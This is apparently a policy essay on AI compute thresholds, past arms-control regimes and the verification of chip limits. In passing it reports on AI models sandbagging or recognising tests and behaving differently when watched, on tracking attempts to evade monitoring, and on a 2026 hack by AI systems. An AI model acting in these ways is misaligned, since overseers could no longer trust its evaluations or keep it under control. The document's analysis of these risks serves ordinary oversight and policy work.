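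## Does compute still measure dangerous capability?

A limit on training compute slows an arms race only if a rival needs a very large training run to get the capability that other states fear. That was a fair assumption for most of the past fifteen years, but it is weaker now because developers need fewer operations for the same result, trained models can do more by computing longer on each question, and weaker developers can train their models on the answers of stronger ones. Many military models never needed much compute.

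### The same capability from fewer operations

The best-documented change is in algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then related capability to training compute:

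capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the training recipe. Models that share a recipe have the same *b*, so we can estimate *k* by comparing large and small models in one family. Across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, *k* averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

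At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will take 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 6², or about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, in two years. A developer with 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need more than nine months for the larger run and eight days for the smaller. The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no yearly gain to a fiftyfold gain. Their central estimate is ninefold when they look only at the models with the best recipes.

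| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | Never |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.1 years |
| 50 times | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.2 years |

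A fixed ceiling therefore only delays a capability. On the central estimate, the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would delay this one by about two and a half years, after which any developer could legally train a model that has it. A ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would not delay it.

The central estimate assumes that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale, which is probably wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Small experiments show slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, combining public designs and datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12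 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency nearly doubled each year.

This strengthens the case for a low ceiling, since developers could not use innovations that help only in runs above it. But it complicates the draft treaty's controls on research. If most of the gain comes from data, officials would have to watch the people who collect and filter text as well as those who design models.

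### Frontier models below the legal thresholds

In December 2026 Anthropic gave the clearest sign yet that current thresholds are too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), presented internal data on successive Claude models. According to a Chinese report on the disclosure, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and many took far less. That compute figure includes training after the first stage, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The largest Claude models may be exceptions, since another commenter there thought they had probably used more.

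New York's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the same as in California's law and the 2023 US executive order, so one of the world's best models can fall below all three. The European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> is more likely to cover such models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers, which would bring more of its own models under the rules.

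Kaplan also thinks that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. If he is right, a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> would not restrain anyone. The disclosure weakens the case for a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> less, because that could still be well below what leading developers use. But it suggests that such a ceiling would have to fall quickly to stay well below their use.

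### More computation for each answer

Developers also improve models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. One method, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good results on tasks it attempts. This has produced reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

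OpenAI's models show how much the later stages can add. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. 机器之心 gives these losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

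GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 is far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A rule that counts all training compute would include the compute used for reinforcement learning, but it would miss the extra computation when someone uses the finished model.

As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, which takes one H100 about half a second at 40 percent utilisation. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens first, it uses about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, which takes about 50 seconds. A military headquarters could thus give a hard problem a hundred times as much computation without any new training. Daley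 (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that this can "add genuinely new capabilities absent a new training run".

Longer reasoning still takes chips. Answering one officer's question takes very few, but a cyber unit that wants ten thousand copies of a model searching an enemy's software day and night needs a data centre. Longer reasoning therefore makes a limit on training runs less effective, but it strengthens the case for limiting the total number of chips.

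### Copied models and small ones

A developer can avoid much of the compute needed for training by asking a stronger model many questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Suppose it trains a published model with 30 billion parameters on a million answers of 10,000 tokens each. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run uses 6 × 30 billion × 10 billion, or about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do this in a little over three days. Under the draft treaty, a cluster of that size could remain undeclared and the run would need no permission.

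The copy would probably match the original only on tasks like those in the collected answers. Even so, its own training compute is a poor measure of what it can do, because it also benefits from the compute used to train the original. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason.

Copying weakens chip denial more than it weakens a shared ceiling. If American companies keep training larger models, a Chinese developer with few chips can train its own model on their outputs unless the companies detect and block it. If both countries obey a ceiling, neither has a stronger new model for the other to copy. They would still have to deal with powerful models built before the agreement.

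Compute was never a useful measure of dangerous capability in specialised military models. A drone maker that trained an image-recognition model on one H100 for a full day, at 40 percent utilisation, would use about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, less than a 250th of what the draft treaty allows without permission. Such models also take less compute to train over time. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. Any ceiling low enough to stop this work would also stop a great deal of ordinary computing.

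### Why compute still matters

The companies with the best models still buy enormous amounts of compute. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers use it to test ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning, so a small final run can depend on a huge amount of earlier work.

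Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because a laboratory has to run many experiments to find an improvement, and some of them must be large if the improvement helps only at large scale. A state with few chips would find fewer such improvements by itself, although it could steal them or read about them. Chips therefore still matter as algorithms improve, but this does not justify a rule that counts only the compute used in the final training run.

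### A falling ceiling or a limit on chips

States could instead lower the ceiling on a schedule. To offset a sixfold yearly gain, a ceiling of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> after one year and 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> after two. But that schedule would soon forbid far more than intended if the true gain were only twofold, and would lower the ceiling much too slowly if it were fiftyfold. A joint technical body would have to keep revising the figure. Its members would often disagree, since the best evidence would be secret and each government would know which figure favoured its own companies.

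Even an accurate ceiling on training compute would not give two rival states equal capabilities. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, a state whose algorithms were six months ahead would get as much from a permitted training run as its rival would from one about 2.4 times as large. Neither state could be sure how advanced the other's algorithms were.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a lower ceiling also brings more developers under the rules and makes enforcement more expensive. They add that faster chips, and methods for training across many scattered sites, would let a violator train a model without a large data centre. Smaller facilities are harder to find, so a ceiling lowered to keep pace with better algorithms may eventually become unenforceable.

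A limit on each country's total stock of AI chips would cover experiments, training, running many copies of a model, and long reasoning. Developers also couldn't evade it by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. But better algorithms would weaken this limit too. If they became six times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could do training work that would take 36 times as many chips today. A fixed stock would slow the race more than a fixed ceiling on single runs, but it would also restrict civilian uses more, because hospitals and shops use the same chips.

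*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes reducing that cost by limiting what developers do with their chips. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. In one example, a developer cuts the share of compute it uses to make models more capable from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share it uses to serve customers from 19 to 51 percent. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year. To work between rival countries, the plan would need auditors who could tell research from ordinary use inside a foreign company, and a way to count reinforcement learning that a company ran on its customers' conversations.

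### Testing the model itself

If the danger lies in what a model can do, states could test that directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it gives an early warning. Loss also falls when algorithms improve, which a count of operations doesn't measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years.

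Kaplan objects that a limit on loss could block the wrong model. It could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. A developer could also make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for low loss, and then recover the capability through reinforcement learning. China could not repeat OpenAI's measurement, because OpenAI measures loss on its own private code. The United States and China would need a common set of texts that no developer had trained on, and access to each other's raw models.

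Tests of the finished model measure dangerous capability more directly than compute does. Examiners could test whether the model can find flaws in software, help design a weapon or carry out AI research without people. Kaplan wants developers to track general capability, attempts to evade monitoring, and the share of AI research done by AI, and to use loss as an early warning. He also favours a waiting period before a developer uses a new model for further AI research.

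General capability scores are useful but noisy. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, their method usually detected it within two to three months, but the method also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations without any acceleration. A government that treated a false alarm as proof of a rival's breakthrough could start a crisis.

Rivals would have to test unreleased models. In November 2026 Anthropic was using an internal model that scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. Examiners would also need assurance that they were testing the right model, and that nobody had trained it to fail or to recognise a test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently. In Chupilkin's experiment, models became less willing to start a war when told that they were being tested.

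A realistic test of a model's ability to attack air-defence networks would require a copy of such a network, which neither side would hand over. They could test it on commercial software instead, but a poor result would prove little, since an air force might give the same model better tools. Any test of a finished model also comes after the dangerous weights exist. Compute remains useful as an earlier trigger for oversight. Daley defends it as a near-term warning sign because a large training run is visible and can leave evidence before the model is complete. States could require a report when a run begins and a capability test before anyone uses the resulting model.

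### Duties on the developer

A government could also regulate a company based on its size or work, regardless of how much compute it used to train any one model. Total spending on compute would be a fairly stable trigger for regulation. Anthropic could not easily hide a $10 billion quarterly compute bill from its own government, even if it trained a frontier model with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

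California's SB 53 is a partial solution because public bodies can check what companies disclose about their safety practices, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains. The state still has to choose which companies to cover. Legal duties can also miss important events. SB 53 did not cover a hack by OpenAI's AI systems in 2026, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

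Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their compute, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as its own risk staff. These evaluators could notice a new training method or an unusually capable internal model that an inspector counting chips would miss.

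An agreement between the United States and China would require each government to declare its developers, including military laboratories that have no customers or published accounts, and to find evaluators the other trusted. American officials would be unlikely to accept a Chinese company's word that its auditors had found nothing dangerous, and Chinese officials would have the same doubts about Anthropic's auditors. Evaluators from other countries might be more acceptable, but they would learn the methods that make small training runs so productive, which developers might guard more closely than their chips.

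## What past controls on materials and past bans on use achieved

Governments have worked with imperfect measures of danger before. Since 1899 they have limited battleships, kept count of uranium, embargoed machine tools, and banned gas, landmines and blinding lasers. Some controls on materials and quantities and some bans on use lasted for decades. Others failed in the first war that tested them or never took effect.

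### Uranium, battleships and machine tools

The most ambitious input control was never put in place. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. Because no state would have owned a dangerous plant, inspectors would not have had to judge whether a national plant was peaceful. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator.

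The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first and controls worked out afterwards. Its own bomb project was under way, and Baruch's plan would have stopped it while the Americans still had their bombs. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

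The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows a state without nuclear weapons to own reactors and enrich uranium, but the state must declare all its nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency verify the declaration. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors measure the material, compare each plant's layout with its declared design, and keep the site under surveillance. All but ten states have promised, under this treaty or a regional one, not to acquire nuclear weapons.

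Early inspections concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite them, and governments then gave the agency much more scope to investigate suspicious sites. Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system. Even under the older system, outsiders discovered each secret programme, or the government abandoned it, before it produced a weapon. This record leaves out India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which tested its first bomb after leaving. It is still a good record, largely because a bomb needs kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, and a state needs a large, expensive plant to make either.

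The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited quantities of a finished weapon. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Inspectors never checked compliance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a British Admiralty paper that called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns, since a battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard. The Admiralty thought it hardly mattered that spies could not detect a small excess in tonnage.

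The limits on battleships held for over a decade. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in those until a second treaty in 1930 capped them for the three largest fleets. The battleship limits ended because Japan, which resented its lower ratio, no longer wanted them. It openly gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

Supplier countries could impose Cold War export controls without the target's consent. From 1949 the United States and its allies ran a committee called CoCom, which kept lists of goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc without the others' approval. Each government policed its own exporters, some much less strictly than others. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. CoCom lasted until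 1994, and Soviet computers trailed Western ones throughout, though central planning was probably also to blame. The embargo did not stop the Soviet Union from matching the American nuclear arsenal. Members kept the embargo going because they feared the same enemy and most of them depended on American protection. Those conditions only partly apply to today's chip controls.

### From gas shells to blinding lasers

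The Hague declarations of 1899 banned shells that spread poison gas, bullets that expand in the body and, for five years, explosives dropped from balloons. They included no way to check compliance. Most armies have kept the rule on bullets, since ordinary bullets work nearly as well for them.

The gas ban lasted less than a year of war. French troops threw tear-gas grenades in August 1914, and in January 1915 Germany fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians. That April, at Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the Allied trenches. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the chlorine attack was technically legal, because the declaration covered only projectiles. Better wording might have delayed the gas war slightly but would hardly have prevented it, since both sides were soon firing poison-gas shells, which the declaration did forbid.

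Rules for submarines failed because obeying them was too dangerous. A submarine was supposed to surface, warn a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. Germany tried to do this early in the First World War but gave it up, because even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink a surfaced submarine. Governments repeated the rule in treaties of 1930 and 1936, and Germany accepted it. In the Second World War Germany abandoned it again, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg tribunal later declined to base Admiral Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the submarine rules, partly because the Allies had broken them too.

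The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and germ weapons but let states keep them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union reserved the right to stop complying if an enemy broke the rule. This threat of retaliation did more to prevent the use of gas than the treaty's text did. In the Second World War, the European armies had large stocks of gas but did not use them against enemies who could retaliate with gas. But Italy used gas against Ethiopians in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too.

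The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, a protocol to the CCW, forbids only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and sets no limit on a laser's power. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or briefly dazzle a driver. Although the protocol provides no inspectors, CNAS considers it one of the most successful bans so far. But armies gave up very little, because dazzling lasers can also take an enemy out of the fight temporarily.

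### Chemicals, germs and landmines

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans by purpose and also tracks materials. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore keep chlorine to treat water, but nobody may put it in a bomb. The convention also lists the most worrying chemicals and their ingredients, and international inspectors visit the factories that handle them. Inspectors need the list to know where to look, and the purpose test covers chemicals that aren't on it. For example, the test already covered the Russian nerve agent Novichok, which the parties listed only after the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury.

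By July 2023, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The convention has made chemical weapons rare, but it has not stopped determined governments from using them. Syria continued to use them after joining in 2013, and Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines its ban by purpose, but it has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiators later drafted an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would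 expose defence work and trade secrets. The objection had some merit, because a germ-weapons laboratory can be small and look like a vaccine laboratory, so inspectors might have missed one even with full access to the declared sites. Still, a programme the size of the Soviet one would have been much harder to hide from regular inspections.

More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which bans their production, storage, transfer and use. Members report on their own stocks, and they have destroyed over 55 million mines. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out. After Russia invaded Ukraine and used mines in large numbers, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025. All five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not allow. The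 five left because they no longer wanted to give up a cheap defensive weapon that their most likely enemy had kept. Verification had not failed, since they had complied for years and withdrew openly.

### Whether states want a limit, and whether they can keep it

Lamberth and Scharre explain this mixed history with two conditions, the desirability and the feasibility of a ban. Desirability depends on a weapon's perceived horror weighed against its military value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but they are also far more useful to their owners, so states have kept them and nearly abolished chemical weapons. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether forces can obey it in practice, whether others can see that they do, and how many states must take part.

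Complete bans have the advantage of being clear. CNAS found that "no gas" and "no blinding lasers" lasted better than rules that allowed submarines or bombers to attack some targets but not others. The US-Soviet missile treaties worked despite being complicated, but they had only two parties and governed peacetime arsenals. Legal form mattered less than one might expect. For example, chemical suppliers have coordinated their export controls since 1985 through the Australia Group, which has no binding treaty.

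The two conditions classify past cases well but are less useful for predicting new ones. Military value is easiest to judge after a war, and in 1907 nobody knew how vulnerable cities would be to bombers. Governments now have the same difficulty judging AI's military value.

### What inspectors see besides the weapon

Coe and Vaynman start from a puzzle. If one state can prove its compliance by opening its bases to the other, why do rivals so seldom agree to limits? Their answer is that access which proves compliance also exposes weakness. In their model, a state will not cheat on a deal if

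[*p* + *m*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *m* is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit of the deal that the cheat stands to lose, *G* is the gain from getting the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. (The full model also discounts future payoffs slightly.)

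Suppose that *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, monitoring must catch about one attempt in three. If the chance is 20 percent, it must catch seven in eight. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring. But closer monitoring also reveals where to strike. Beyond some point, the other side would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If catching cheats takes more access than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

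Governments between the world wars limited battleships but not armies or air forces, because limits on those were harder to check from outside. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so inspectors would have had to go inside them to check. Britain refused such inspections, largely because its military stores were so low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have convinced France that Britain's promise to defend it was worthless.

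Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The places they most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. At the time, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States went to war in 2003.

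Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. In the 1980s the United States demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for narrower access, including a sensor at a factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

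Coe and Vaynman chose three rivalries that account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the problem important, but three cases cannot show how often it decides the outcome. Good inspections also do not guarantee that a treaty survives. The intermediate-range missile treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe both had inspectors, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists both among the treaties that governments have since abandoned. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal before verification is worth discussing.

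### Telling a warship from a freighter

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* classifies weapons by distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors must get closer when the two uses look alike, and closer inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. The table gives an example of each combination.

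| | Military and civilian uses look different | Military and civilian uses look alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles after 1970: several agreed limits | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships: limits without inspectors | Satellites after 1970, cyber weapons: no agreed limits |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, some of which moved between categories over time, and most of the outcomes fit their theory. In 1967, for example, West Germany feared that nuclear inspectors would steal industrial secrets but raised no concern about its other military secrets. Its officials also saw that inspections could make an attack less likely by showing the Soviet Union that there was no German bomb.

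Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, as satellites took on more military and commercial jobs. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle counted as a weapon.

The two papers differ on why Washington and Moscow failed to freeze their missiles in 1964 but agreed to limits in the SALT talks soon afterwards. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962 but could not tell missiles from space rockets, because both used the same boosters and pads. Later the missiles moved into silos and the space rockets grew larger, which made them easier to tell apart. The better satellites and the clearer difference were probably both necessary, since a silo is easy to recognise only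 if someone can photograph it.

### Where AI would fall

Vaynman and Volpe place military AI in the "dead zone," the bottom right of the table. But the four technologies that governments now argue about differ from one another.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips | No | Widely, mostly for civilian work |
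| Frontier models | No | Widely, in both |
| Small drones | Seldom | Widely, in both |
| Nuclear command | Yes | Only for nuclear forces |

Vaynman and Volpe's study is hard to apply to chips because they left out components such as microprocessors. They note that states have never agreed to limit most technologies of that kind. By their test, a limit on military chips alone would be in the dead zone. A cap on all AI chips would avoid half the problem, because an inspector could count chips without knowing what they were for. Such a cap would resemble safeguards on uranium, except that a data centre holds many more secrets than a reactor. Baker thinks that inspection methods which protect those secrets could reduce the difficulty to about that of nuclear verification, but engineers would first have to develop them.

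Frontier models and small drones are in the dead zone on both counts, though drones were not always there. Vaynman and Volpe judge that military drones were easy to recognise until about 2006, before cheap commercial models spread. For technologies in the dead zone they suggest rules on behaviour, though violations come to light only after the damage is done. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea is an encouraging precedent. It set rules for how warships should behave near each other, and naval officers from the two sides met regularly to discuss complaints.

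An inspector who could see inside a nuclear command system would learn how to disable it. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is therefore a better guide here than the system's single purpose and lack of a civilian counterpart, which suggest that nuclear command should be the easiest of the four. States may still keep a promise without inspectors if they have little wish to break it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that a government confident it could retaliate after a first strike has less reason to take dangerous risks with AI, though he accepts that there is little evidence yet.

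### States ban what they value least

The list of successful bans is a poor guide to how often bans succeed, because many of them, as CNAS acknowledges, cover weapons that were not very effective. Armies gave up blinding lasers and expanding bullets but kept submarines and bombers. A ban on AI weapons that armies badly want would probably do worse than the average past ban. Gas is a partial exception, because it is useful for forcing enemy troops to fight in masks, yet most states have given it up.

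Input controls have a similar bias. Many of the states that accepted nuclear safeguards had no bomb programme or relied on an ally's bombs, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept their own. The 1922 naval treaty is better evidence that states will limit something they prize, because battleships were then the main measure of naval power. But the treaty capped battleships rather than banning them, and it preserved the British and American lead over Japan. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that successful limits have often served several aims at once, including gaining an advantage.

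Much older cases suggest that rivalry matters more than the type of control. In 1139 the Church forbade Christians to use crossbows against each other, but within decades they were common in European armies. Japan's rulers controlled production instead. From 1607 they moved gunsmiths to one city and approved every order, and guns played almost no part in Japanese warfare for 250 years. The success of these input controls seems to have depended on the absence of a strong rival. In England, Henry VIII restricted guns to the rich in 1523 but dropped the rule 20 years later, when he went to war with France. Japan had no such enemy until American warships arrived in 1853.

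The United States and China agreed in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence that they would accept limits on AI models and drones. Neither country wants software to launch its nuclear missiles, whereas both want better models and drones, and each is the other's main rival.

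## Can limits on compute be verified?

Nuclear inspectors compare the uranium a state declares with the uranium they can measure. Inspectors of AI chips would need to make a similar comparison. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three tasks: following new chips from the factory, finding existing chips that a state has not declared, and checking what the declared chips are doing. A state can cheat if inspectors fail at any one of these. For example, a state that has hidden 10,000 chips can train a model on them no matter how closely inspectors watch the declared ones.

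### Following new chips

New chips are the easiest to control because so few factories make them. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips, and only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and shipment to a declared data centre. Secret factories are unlikely for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a plant able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complicated to build covertly.

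Smugglers have already taken many Nvidia chips into China, so inspectors could not rely on shipping papers. They could instead locate a chip by having servers in known places send it a message and time the reply. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the method fails if someone extracts that key. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect their keys against a major state.

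A treaty would also have to cover the chips China makes itself. The scheme Koopmanschap and Barten describe halts production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, so SMIC would have to let inspectors into its plants or shut them down. SMIC's methods for making advanced chips without EUV machines are among the industrial secrets China has most reason to protect. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules on its own companies.

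### Finding chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips already in existence worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of those, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. One percent of that million, or about 10,000 chips, would be enough for a serious violation of a low compute ceiling. Tracing a chip to its owner also does not show which building it is in.

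Satellites can find large sites even if the owner doesn't disclose them. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually sheds the heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are unusual on a building that small, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have them. But a site with 1,000 H100s needs only air-cooled equipment like that on hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

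Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. Their figure rests on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer's image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four data centres are too few to show exactly where detection stops. Intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberate hiding would make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

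The table compares these sizes with the proposed ceilings, again assuming 40 percent utilisation.

| H100s at the site | Can satellites find it? | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Unlikely | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, if nobody hides it | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
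| 100,000 | Yes, unless well hidden | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A state could exceed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within a month, using a cluster a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably detect. A ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP is much easier to verify, because a cluster just below the detection limit would need about eight years to reach it. But if Anthropic's chief science officer is right, developers can stay at the frontier without training a model that large, so the higher ceiling would restrain them less. Satellite monitoring will also become less effective as chips improve, because clusters below the detection limit of 10 megawatts will have more computing power.

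Electricity records can help find smaller sites, but only if the power company cooperates and the site does not generate its own power. There are also many sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and many ordinary businesses draw that much power too. They expect the search for hidden chips to become unworkable before the other two tasks do. Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips, but think that looking for secret data centres may work if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips matter.

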